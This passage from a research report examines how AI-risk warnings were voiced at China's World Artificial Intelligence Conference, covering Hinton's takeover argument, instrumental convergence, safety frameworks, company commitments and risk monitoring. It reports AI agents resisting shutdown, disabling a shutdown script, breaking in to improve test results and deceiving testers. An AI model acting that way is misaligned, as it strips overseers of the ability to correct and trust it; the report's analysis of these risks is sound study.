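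Several outlets presented the lecture as Hinton's first in China. Pandaily called the trip his first to speak at a public event there. *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (Song and Chen, 2025), a report for the trade newspaper China Electronics News, used the phrase 首次现身演讲, which suggests a first speech in person. That is probably correct, since Concordia AI thinks this was his first visit to the country. But he had already addressed a Chinese audience in June 2023, when he closed the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, with a talk called "Two Paths to Intelligence". If 2025 was his first visit, he must have given that talk remotely. Some speakers at that conference took part online, according to PolicyCN's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*.

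Hinton had already given much of this warning in his Beijing talk. According to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he said that superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he used to think and that such systems would become extremely good at deceiving people. He knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, two academics who have long warned about advanced AI, spoke at the same event, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened a forum there on safety and alignment. The Beijing conference is therefore at least as strong a candidate as WAIC for the main Chinese venue for such warnings in 2023.

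Hinton did not write his Shanghai lecture, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", specifically for WAIC. He had used the same title for a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as the abstract shows (Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, 2023), and again in Bristol on 2 June 2025, eight weeks before WAIC, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. Chinese listeners therefore heard roughly what British and American audiences had heard, and there is no sign that he softened it for his hosts.

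### The lecture as an argument

The lecture runs from the way language models work to a proposal for diplomacy. The argument has eight points:

1. Language models understand language much as people do. Hinton contrasted two traditions in AI. One treats intelligence as reasoning with symbols and rules. The other, which he associated with Alan Turing and John von Neumann, starts from learning in networks like the brain's. He compared words to Lego bricks. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and it adjusts these until the words in a sentence fit together, or "shake hands". He added that people may be a kind of language model themselves, since they too invent details when they recall distant events.

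2. Digital systems can share knowledge far faster than people can. A model stores what it has learned as a set of numbers called weights, and any suitable computer can run a copy. Identical copies can study different material and pool the changes to their weights, whereas a teacher has to put everything into words. Brains use much less energy, but if energy were no constraint, Hinton thinks digital intelligence would come out ahead, as TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Raises Alarm on AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reports.

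3. Agents with goals will try to survive and gain more control. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, quote him as saying that agents will want first to survive and second to achieve the goals people assign to them. More control helps with those goals.

4. A system cleverer than people could persuade them not to switch it off. At that point, he said, people would be like three-year-olds dealing with adults. He had made much the same prediction two years earlier, according to Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*.

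5. People are in the position of someone raising a tiger cub. The cub makes a charming pet, but the owner must either train it not to attack or get rid of it before it grows up.

6. Getting rid of AI is not possible, because it is too useful in fields such as healthcare, education and climate science. That leaves training.

7. All countries want to prevent AI from taking over, even if they compete over everything else.

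8. Countries should therefore form an international community of AI safety institutes and share their methods for making AI benevolent. They could keep secret the methods that make it more intelligent. Hinton compared this to bringing up children: people differ over how to make a child clever, but everyone wants the child to be good.

Every report gives the same gist of these points, but the exact words are less certain. Jin and Qian print the same quotations as TMTPost, so the two reports amount to one source. The news agency AFP quotes the tiger remark differently, as Bailey and Lin heard it, and some of the English quotations in circulation may have been translated back from Chinese. The often-repeated estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades comes from a speech Hinton gave in December 2024.

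Hinton's tiger comparison illustrates his argument but adds no evidence. He presents only two options, training AI or eliminating it, and then rules out elimination because AI is useful. A government could also delay more capable systems until the training works. Hinton leaves out this option, which campaigners for a pause in AI development prefer.

The argument also depends on machines becoming more intelligent than people. Xu Zongben, a mathematician at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, doubted at the same conference that current models were leading to that. He said they were confined to "finite-dimensional" techniques and could hardly reach the essence of intelligence, according to Song and Chen. He wanted researchers to judge them with the mathematics of limits, by checking whether a network's answer stabilizes as the network gets deeper. If Xu is right, the danger depends on a later technology,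 and Hinton's remaining points would apply to that instead.

Hinton also told Zhou that chatbots which handle images and sound as well as text are already conscious, a more disputed claim. Zhang (2025) reports his reasoning in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai*. People can use a word correctly while holding a false theory of what it means, and he thinks most people do this with "conscious". His example was a shower of metal rods thrown into the air. Far more rods will be nearly horizontal than nearly vertical, because there is only one vertical line and a whole circle of horizontal ones, but people assume the numbers will be equal. If the rods point in random directions, about 1.7 percent lie within one degree of horizontal and about 0.015 percent within one degree of vertical. The example shows that intuitions about ordinary words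 can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that chatbots have experiences. The warning about control doesn't depend on chatbots being conscious, because an agent with no inner life could still copy itself or mislead its operator.

### Whether AI agents would seek control

Hinton's prediction about control rests on an idea he had described to an American magazine in 2023. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) quotes him as saying that getting more control is a "very general subgoal" that helps with almost all goals. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its website online. The agent can't do this after being deleted, so avoiding deletion helps with the job. Getting more passwords, more servers and a larger budget would help too. The agent would have reason to take these steps even if nobody had given it a drive to survive or gain power. Specialists call this instrumental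 convergence, meaning that very different goals lead to the same useful intermediate steps.

The reported wording in Shanghai is slightly stronger than this reasoning supports. It lists survival as a separate goal, ahead of the assigned task, but the website agent needs to survive only to complete the task. The tiger comparison is also misleading. Tigers are dangerous because they evolved instincts to hunt, and Hinton had pointed out in Beijing that AI systems did not evolve and might lack the competitive, aggressive goals of humans and their ancestors. He called this a "fairly small advantage". It is small because the website agent can cause trouble without being aggressive.

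Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a more direct answer at the same Beijing conference. He said designers could control future systems by setting their goals through a cost function, a formula that scores how undesirable each outcome is. The system would choose the actions with the lowest expected cost, so its designers could make sure it had no desire to dominate. They could, for instance, attach a very high cost to resisting a shutdown.

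This would work only if the formula covered every kind of resistance. An agent that persuades its operator to leave it running hasn't resisted in any obvious sense, and Hinton expects agents to use persuasion. LeCun also acknowledged that nobody had yet built the design he was describing. Today's agents learn their behaviour from large amounts of text and from rewards during training, and their developers can't simply write down the goals they will end up with. His objection is therefore better as a research proposal than as a reason to trust current systems.

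Richard Sutton told another Shanghai conference on 11 September 2025 that fear of AI was exaggerated and that certain organisations and people stoked it because they benefited from it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Some companies may well profit from describing their products as dangerously powerful, but their motives don't settle whether an agent would avoid deletion. The charge is also hard to apply to Hinton, who gave up his job at Google before making most of his warnings.

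Later evidence partly supports Hinton. In two cases from China's third AI Safety Governance Framework (the disabled shutdown script and the break-ins to improve test results), escaping a restriction helped with a task. These incidents show that the behaviour can occur, but not that every agent with a goal will behave this way. Hinton and LeCun therefore disagree mainly about whether engineers can reliably prevent it, which Hinton told Rothman nobody knew how to do.

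### Whether governments would cooperate to prevent it

Hinton told Jin and Qian that people cooperate when their interests align, and that no country wants AI to take over. He said a country that found a good way to prevent this would be very happy to share it. He proposed that each country do its own research on making AI benevolent and publish the results.

The first half of this is easy to accept, but it is less clear that a shared interest would lead to shared effort. A country that delays its models to make them safer bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while every other country gets part of the benefit. Rushing ahead may give a country a commercial or military lead within a year, and the danger it adds is uncertain and falls on everyone.

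Hinton's proposal avoids some of this problem, since he asked countries to share safety methods but didn't ask them to slow down or reveal how they make models more capable. The proposal depends on whether researchers can separate safety methods from capability methods, and he told Zhou he wasn't sure they could. Methods for training a model to be kind might work now but fail on a much more intelligent one, just as Newton's laws work at ordinary speeds but fail near the speed of light. Zhang reports that Hinton considered the separation worth serious research but possibly unworkable.

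Companies also have a commercial reason to keep some safety methods private, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. When Altman spoke in Beijing in 2023, he described OpenAI's alignment research as a way to make assistants both helpful and safe. He encouraged researchers to share more of their work while respecting intellectual property. A company might be much more willing to publish a test for deception than the training method that removed it.

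Dong Ting gives a different reason to expect little from such appeals. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) opens with Hinton's lecture and describes scientists and policymakers from China, America and Europe nodding gravely at his warning. Dong writes that experts at conference after conference identify shared risks and sign declarations, but the world returns to fierce competition as soon as the panels end. The essay first appeared in China Daily, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy later posted it.

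Dong argues that countries and companies now compete over how to define the risk. A nuclear blast and climate change can be measured, but nobody can prove to everyone that the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or takeover. Each player therefore prefers the definition that suits it. Talk of existential risk from frontier models draws attention to American companies and makes them essential partners in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on ethics builds on its experience as a regulator. China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Companies also choose safety benchmarks on which they do well. Instead of one comprehensive agreement, Dong recommends "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries test different systems of rules in practice and learn from one another.

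The complaint about declarations fits WAIC's non-binding texts, but the explanation is weaker. Dong attributes the language of existential risk to the United States, but American researchers and companies used that language more than the American government did. A few days before Hinton spoke, President Donald Trump had published a strategy that promised to remove "onerous regulation" of AI. In February, as Bailey and Lin point out, the United States and Britain had refused to sign the appeal from the Paris AI summit.

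The recommendation also assumes that governments can recover from a failed experiment. That is reasonable for discrimination or job losses, but if Hinton is right about loss of control, one country's failure could harm all the others before they could learn from it. Dong accepts that technical research and contingency plans are necessary whichever definition is adopted, which is compatible with the kind of exchange Hinton proposed.

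### Yan Junjie and the benefits of many owners

Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, gave a far more cheerful speech at the same opening. He described AI as a new productive force that was continually strengthening individuals and society. He said people were already using it in ways its makers had not expected, such as reading ancient scripts, simulating flight and designing telescopes. He also cited large savings in the time and cost of making marketing material. By MiniMax's own figures, reported in a second article by Zhang (2025), AI was writing 70 percent of the company's code and doing 90 percent of its data analysis.

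Yan's main prediction was that many companies or organisations would hold AI, not just one. This would make it available to more people and keep the cost of using it "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控).

His speech addresses fears of monopoly, which Li Qiang had also raised that morning, but not Hinton's concerns. Competition between many owners should make AI cheaper and stop any one company from dictating terms. It would also create more systems that someone could lose control of and put more pressure on each company to release its next model quickly.

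### Zheng Nanning on self-improving AI

Zheng Nanning, an engineer and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, described four stages of AI at the main forum. In the first, people typed in rules and expert knowledge. In the second, they picked out the useful features of the data for the machine. In the third and current stage, models learn from raw data. In the fourth, which he called "intent-driven", people would set a task and the machine would perceive the world, make plans and work with other agents to complete it.

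Presenting a slide on safety, Zheng said that AI was showing a capacity to improve itself and would develop faster once it took charge of its own training. It could then "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", in Concordia AI's translation. In this process, known as recursive self-improvement, a model designs a better successor, the successor is better at designing models, and each round may leave people less time to check the result. Yan's 70 percent would be an early step toward this, although writing code under engineers' direction is a long way from deciding what to train and when to stop.

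Zheng also warned that companies and countries that deploy AI quickly might gain a temporary strategic advantage, but would probably make the technology harder to explain and oversee. This is in tension with Hinton's faith in shared interests, because if speed brings even a temporary advantage, governments have a reason to delay the caution they all favour.

Zheng's position makes his slide more important than its length suggests. In April 2025 he had briefed the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party, at a study session on AI. According to Concordia AI, he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI. Hinton, a foreign Nobel laureate, gave the same warning, which shows what the organisers were willing to put on stage. Zheng's slide also shows that someone with access to China's leaders takes the warning seriously, but it isn't evidence that he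 said the same thing to the Politburo in April, or that its members agreed.

### Yu Xiaohui on weapons

At the plenary on development and safety, Yu Xiaohui raised the danger of misuse rather than loss of control. Yu leads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank. He called the rapid development of AI a "double-edged sword" and warned that people could misuse advanced systems in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

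The two dangers call for different precautions. A developer can guard against misuse by testing how much a model helps with dangerous work, making it refuse certain requests and limiting who has access. These measures do little about a model that deceives its testers, and a perfectly obedient model would not stop a user with bad intentions.

Yu's warning went further than the official WAIC texts, none of which mentions these weapons. It matters because CAICT evaluates the safety of AI systems, advises the government on policy and helps to write technical standards. If its staff consider weapons misuse a real possibility, they could, unlike Hinton, add it to the tests that Chinese developers face.

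Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre for innovation at the national planning commission, told the same plenary that countries should work together on frontier safety research, standards and policy. The commission has a say in almost every part of China's AI policy.

### Eric Schmidt, Harry Shum and the two leading powers

The main forum also included a conversation between Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive who now chairs the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Both argued that keeping AI under human control required cooperation between China and the United States.

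Schmidt used the old rivalry between Google and Microsoft to argue that healthy competition moves an industry forward. But he thought the US and Chinese governments should talk and agree on red lines in critical areas, including weapons control and systems that copy themselves. He cited Henry Kissinger's idea of common goals and suggested that the countries could learn from how they established diplomatic relations. He also proposed exchanges of people and talks on non-proliferation, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. He said that AI would begin to improve itself within a few years and that everyone had to make sure the process did not "spiral out of control".

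Shum made more modest suggestions, including joint basic research and regular talks on specific topics, which could build trust between the two sides. Regular talks on one narrow subject are easier to set up than a treaty and more likely to continue through a dispute over chips.

Schmidt praised Chinese companies for releasing their leading models with open weights, while most leading American models remained closed. But open weights would make a red line on self-copying systems much harder to enforce, because a company can't recall a model after releasing it. Schmidt also wanted developers to build guardrails into models during training, but a user with the weights and enough skill may be able to remove the guardrails with further training.

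Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist and Turing Award winner, said people felt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans across most kinds of work, was approaching faster than they had imagined. He said a wave of commercial uses would follow, making safety more important. He was equally concerned that a few countries and companies held most of the technology. Many Chinese officials shared this concern.

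### The main stages of 2024 and 2026

Concordia AI judged that the main forum had also given safety substantial emphasis in 2024, before Hinton's lecture. That year Zhou Bowen introduced what he called the "45-degree law", which holds that AI developers should improve safety in proportion to capability, following the diagonal on a graph of the two. He also proposed yellow lines as warnings and red lines that developers must not cross.

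The 45-degree law is hard to apply because capability and safety have no common unit. Nobody can say whether a model that solves a fifth more mathematics problems is also a fifth safer. In 2025 Zhou tried to make the idea more specific with five levels of AI, each with its own safety standards. At the fourth level, a system would outperform 99 percent of human experts in many fields and would need the ability to reflect on its own development. He also called for research into 内生安全, "built-in safety", which he compared to an immune system rather than an external firewall. Huo described the law as a leading Chinese example of frontier safety thinking, so it has at least some support inside the planning commission.

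American executives had stopped coming by 2026, but well-known foreign scientists still spoke. Sutton, who had called fear of AI exaggerated ten months earlier, gave a keynote at the main forum, according to Yicai's *WAIC Highlights Part Two*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, introduced the United Nations' framework for governing AI. He has become almost as prominent a critic of the AI race as Hinton.

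Bengio's 2026 proposals were more practical than Hinton's lecture. Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* reports that Bengio asked for mandatory safety verification, standard methods of managing risk and a fair distribution of the gains from AI. Developers would have to show that a system was safe, and presumably withhold it if they couldn't. Neither Xi's speech nor the Chair's Statement from the same conference contains such a requirement.

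## Safety forums and private meetings around the conference

Fewer than one in six of WAIC's forums deal with AI safety or governance, but these forums and the private meetings around them host the most detailed discussions of frontier AI risk. Concordia AI counted 15 such forums in 2024 and 16 in 2025, out of more than 100 each year. The number for 2026 is unclear, but the programme had grown to nearly 160 forums, so about 25 would have had to cover safety or governance to keep the same share.

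### What the forum count measures

Concordia AI, a consultancy in this field, hosts one of the forums and releases reports around the conference, such as its yearly *State of AI Safety in China*. It would benefit from reporting growing interest, so its count, which showed almost no change, is fairly credible.

The category is a bigger problem, because "governance" can cover almost any discussion of AI policy. For example, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance ran a forum on 27 July 2025. According to its *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), the organisers launched four books on uses of AI in finance, education, government services and cars, and opened a youth competition on the environment. Safety came up in the closing discussion, where Nicole Wong, an adviser to Malaysia's deputy prime minister, raised AI scams and attacks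 on critical infrastructure, and the investor Cyrus Hodes said that machines might soon surpass human cognition. Concordia would presumably count this as a safety and governance forum, although frontier risk took up little of it.

Relevant sessions can also have titles that don't mention risk. At a 2026 forum on "Global AI Governance and Sustainable Development", Fudan University researchers released a report on the risks of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released*, 2026). Some warnings come up in sessions on other subjects, as when Zhou Bowen presented his five levels of AI and their safety standards at a plenary mainly about science.

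The count doesn't measure audience size either. The 2025 Tsinghua forum drew over 500 people in person and nearly half a million livestream viewers, partly through the Chinese internet companies Tencent and Sohu. If those figures are right, a governance forum can reach a sizeable domestic audience without newspaper coverage. But the organisers' figures may be unreliable. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) reports just over 300 attendees and 150,000 online views for the following year's forum, yet describes it as the institute's largest at WAIC.

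### The 2025 plenary and CnAISDA

Safety had a more prominent place in the 2025 program, although the number of forums hardly changed. In 2024, the three leading forums covered global governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers. The 2025 Development and Safety Plenary was the first main forum or plenary at WAIC to focus explicitly on safety. It lasted three hours, and a full recording is public.

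The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) ran the plenary. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. Its members launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) lists the founders, which include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two state-affiliated think tanks, one of them CAICT.

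The Carnegie Endowment traces the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. Well-connected people later took up the cause, including Andrew Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Tsinghua professor Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

At the plenary, Huo Fupeng of the national planning commission said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia, no official had publicly confirmed this before. Foreign safety institutes had reason to want that confirmation, because they needed to know whether CnAISDA was a group of academics or something closer to an official partner. There is no sign, however, that CnAISDA has the legal power to make a company hand over a model for testing.

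In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Triolo argues that Beijing is spreading AI safety work across laboratories, universities and standards bodies, as it has done with semiconductors. He suggests that foreign observers, who had spent much of the previous two years asking where China's AI safety institute was, may have been asking the wrong question. He saw a division of labour in 2026, with Shanghai building the tools for testing models and Beijing defining which risks to test for. His account describes the research well but leaves open who would decide that a model was too dangerous to release.

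### The company commitments

The plenary's most concrete result was an update to voluntary safety commitments that CAICT promotes among Chinese companies. The first version dates from December 2024. Its first five commitments are unchanged and cover safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security and openness about models.

The sixth commitment previously covered research on frontier safety and named AI agents and robots as examples. In the new version, companies also promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess abuse in high-risk situations, but the text omits the examples and does not define a frontier risk. A new seventh commitment is to take part in international discussions of safety.

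The phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin also signed the commitments, bringing the total to 22 companies. None of the five is best known for developing frontier models. CAICT also published short summaries of 43 common practices for keeping the commitments, which Concordia found too generic to reveal much about any one company. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a signatory has changed how it tests its models.

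### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory released its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at the same conference, with Concordia as co-author. Concordia calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. It covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research and development that AI systems carry out without adequate human control;
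- deception and scheming;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

The framework turns Zhou's yellow and red lines into a procedure. A developer tests a model in each area and compares the results with both lines. If the model stays below the yellow line, the developer can release it and keep monitoring it. If the model falls between the lines, the developer has to add safeguards and control the release more tightly. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both. This procedure avoids one weakness of the 45-degree law because nobody has to measure capability and safety on the same scale.

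The laboratory and Concordia applied the procedure to 18 leading models, and none crossed a red line. The two organizations set the lines themselves, so the result is reassuring only if the lines are well placed.

The laboratory also has a conflict of interest because it develops its own models, including the InternLM family. Triolo considers this experience a technical advantage, since people who train large models understand how they fail, but it also means the laboratory may end up judging its competitors. He found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek before their release, or that its results automatically influenced regulators. The framework remains a guideline that developers can ignore.

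### Concordia AI's forums

Concordia has used its WAIC forum to bring together well-known foreign scientists and Chinese researchers with some standing in policy. According to Concordia AI, the speakers on 5 July 2024 included Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen, the former Baidu president Zhang Yaqin and three members of a United Nations advisory body on AI. Concordia posted a Chinese summary of its 2025 forum on WeChat, which gave domestic readers some access to the discussion.

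By 2026 the event was called the "Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum". Concordia AI lists open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance as the forum's main subjects. Bengio and Zhou returned, and the American sociologist Alondra Nelson, the UN's technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill and Xue Lan also spoke.

### The risk monitoring platform

On 19 July 2026 Concordia launched version 2.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform at WAIC. The platform compares models from different companies on the same tests, which companies' own safety reports usually can't do.

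The first version covered 15 leading developers from around the world and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, each model receives one score for capability and another for safety. The biology capability tests include finding faults in laboratory procedures, and four models did better at this than human experts. The safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. A capable model that rarely refuses gets a high "risk index".

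Safeguards were weak in this first round, which covered the third quarter of 2025. On one set of harmful questions about biology, only 15 percent of models refused more than four-fifths of the time, and 35 percent refused less than one-fifth. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety, so they would fall below the 45-degree line on Zhou's graph.

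Concordia did not favour Chinese companies in its results. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas. The index for DeepSeek and two other Chinese model families rose early and then fell in the three areas of misuse, while the biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. Open-weight models were generally about as capable and safe as closed ones, except in biology, where they did worse.

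Over the year to that report, the highest risk index for any model rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry. Concordia was tracking a cumulative maximum, which can never go down. One reckless release can raise it while most other models get safer, so these increases do not necessarily mean that models in general became riskier.

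The measure of loss of control is the least direct. It relies partly on an honesty test in which only four models scored above 80 out of 100. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. But a model that gives false answers in a test may never resist a shutdown, and a dishonest model able to recognise the test could still pass it.

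In early 2026, Concordia found that the trends had diverged, with safeguards against misuse improving but safety against loss of control stagnating. In August it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" on the new platform and that several models had crossed a key threshold. That would be a much larger rise than the 17 to 50 percent in the first report, but part of it may come from differences between the two versions of the platform, so the figures are not safely comparable.

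### The Shanghai Consensus

The strongest collective warning of 2025 came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. Bengio, Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell started it in Oxford in October 2023. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) lists the later meetings in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in April 2026.

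The Shanghai meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, ending the day before WAIC opened. The Safe AI Forum, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory organised it, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue and Fu signed the resulting statement, the Shanghai Consensus. So did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher who advises Elon Musk's company xAI.

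The signatories made three demands:

1. Frontier AI developers should provide assurance that their systems are safe. This puts the burden of proof on the company, so that nobody has to wait for evidence of harm before objecting to a release.

2. The world should commit to red lines for AI behaviour, and these should be verifiable. A ban on self-copying would be a behavioural red line, for example. To make it verifiable, outsiders would need some way to check that a developer was keeping to it.

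3. There should be more investment in research on AI that is "safe by design", meaning that safety comes from how engineers build the system and doesn't depend on filters they add afterwards.

Unlike the Shanghai Declaration of 2024, which has official backing but no named authors, the Consensus names its authors and has no official standing. Some of those authors have access to Chinese leaders.

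The two texts also conflict on substance. The Declaration lets each country arrange testing according to its "national conditions", whereas a global red line would have to apply everywhere. The Declaration calls only for human supervision, while the Consensus warns that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". At earlier IDAIS meetings, the signatories had described such risks mostly as lying in the future, but in Shanghai they wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures.

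At the next meeting, in London, the scientists focused more on attacks that people carry out with AI than on loss of control. According to Tsinghua AIR, they warned that groups with limited technical skill might gain some of a state's cyberattack methods within a year.

### Open and closed meetings

Journalists could watch some of these events in full, but the others left only a statement or a short summary.

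| Event | Who could follow it | What became public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and Safety Plenary, 2025 | Anyone, through the recording | Agenda, summary, full recording | Concordia AI |
| Tsinghua governance forum, 2025 | Attendees and livestream viewers | Detailed summary | Institute for AI International Governance |
| IDAIS meeting, 2025 | Participating scientists and policy experts | Signed statement | Concordia AI |
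| Hinton's meetings with officials, 2025 | People in the room | Readouts | Concordia AI |
| Crisis-coordination workshop, 2025 | Participants only | Subject, hosts, participants' regions | Concordia AI |
| CnAISDA evening dialogue, 2026 | More than 70 participants | Summary with the main speakers' names | Institute for AI International Governance |

The workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI is the least visible of these. Concordia, two Tsinghua institutes, two Oxford groups and the Carnegie Endowment brought together people from industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier for a company employee or government adviser to speak frankly, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the Chinese participants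 proposed anything or only listened.

Before the conference, Hinton, Yao, Eric Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Chen spoke of coordinating development with safety, and his guests agreed that progress had to be "balanced with safety". During the conference, Hinton told Long Teng, a vice minister of science, that AI had to remain under human control. Concordia thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with both officials, since his public speeches were about little else, but the readouts of the meetings do not specify which risks they discussed.

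On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a "closed-door" evening dialogue on critical infrastructure, a subject that had its own point in that year's Chair's Statement. Tsinghua published an English account of the dialogue four days later. The participants included members of delegations from the United States, Britain, India and other countries, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. Yao opened the discussion by dividing the risks of frontier AI into misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means that people's own thinking weakens as they rely on machines. Researchers then presented ways to test models and rate safety work.

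Some proposals made around the 2026 conference were more practical than the official texts. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology researcher at the Asia Society, describes a session on artificial general intelligence where speakers argued that countries could cooperate without agreeing on the same laws. They would need a common way of classifying AI incidents, a shared format for reporting them, and agreed thresholds for urgency. The precedent was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, through which the American and Soviet navies reduced the risk of accidental clashes while remaining rivals.

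Several people also told Graylin, unprompted, that they supported an international safety-testing standard modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. He doesn't identify them, so their influence is impossible to judge.

### Whether WAIC is the main venue in China

By 2025, WAIC was the most prominent Chinese conference for warnings about frontier AI. Its participants included the premier and several of the best-known scientists in the field, and it held a plenary on safety. It is harder to say that WAIC was the main domestic venue, because other conferences also cover the subject and there seems to be no comparable count of their safety sessions.

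WAIC's closest rival is the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where Hinton gave much the same warning in 2023. WAIC has more political weight, but a research conference may be a better place to reach the engineers who build models.

The World Internet Conference works on AI risk throughout the year. In March 2026, more than 50 experts met in person and online to plan its report on frontier AI risk and how countries might manage it together, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Its Wuzhen summit in November 2025 included a Frontier AI Models Forum. China Daily listed the chief engineer of the CAC, the internet regulator, among the participants. The theme was "High-Level Security", another translation of *anquan*.

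The same organisation held a symposium on "frontier AI safety risks" in Beijing on 15 July 2026, two days before WAIC opened. Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI* describes a discussion quite different from others on that subject. Wang Wei, the chief operating officer of Weibo, worried that AI could erode trust and disrupt "the order of public opinion". Pan Jianfeng of the security company 360 said his team had found 23 vulnerabilities in the AI agent OpenClaw and ten similar products. Others criticised Anthropic for hiding tracking code in its programming tool to detect people copying its models.

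The article does not mention loss of control. This fits the guess that speakers can talk more freely at a Shanghai event than at one run by the CAC. But a single report in an edition for foreign readers is weak evidence, and only weeks later a senior CAC official warned publicly about models escaping their test environments.

It is unclear how much the Zhongguancun Forum, Beijing's yearly science and technology event, deals with AI risk. At the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, held in Shanghai like WAIC, Richard Sutton gave an opening keynote in September 2025 in which he called fear of AI exaggerated. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, he expected machines to surpass human intelligence and power to flow naturally to the most intelligent agents, which is close to what Hinton fears. But Sutton described this as the next step in the evolution of the universe and told people to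 embrace it with "courage, pride and a sense of adventure". One keynote doesn't represent the views of a whole conference, and Sutton also spoke at WAIC the following year.

Many of the same people appear at several of these events. Zeng Yi, who chaired the World Internet Conference's meeting in March, had spoken at Concordia's WAIC forum in 2024. Xue Lan advises the World Internet Conference's AI committee, signed the Shanghai Consensus, and spoke at the 2025 plenary and at three of the 2026 events in Shanghai. Adding up the speakers at each forum therefore overstates how many Chinese experts are giving these warnings, and a speaker absent from one conference may have made the same point at another.

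## How Chinese broadcasters and newspapers reported the warnings

Chinese newspapers and websites carried warnings from WAIC about losing control of AI, and one national party newspaper put such a warning in a headline. They often shortened or weakened the warnings, and different outlets chose different warnings to report. State television is harder to assess. In 2026 a CCTV programme cut Xi Jinping's main passage on safety to one sentence, but it did the same to his other three observations and kept his phrase about loss of control.

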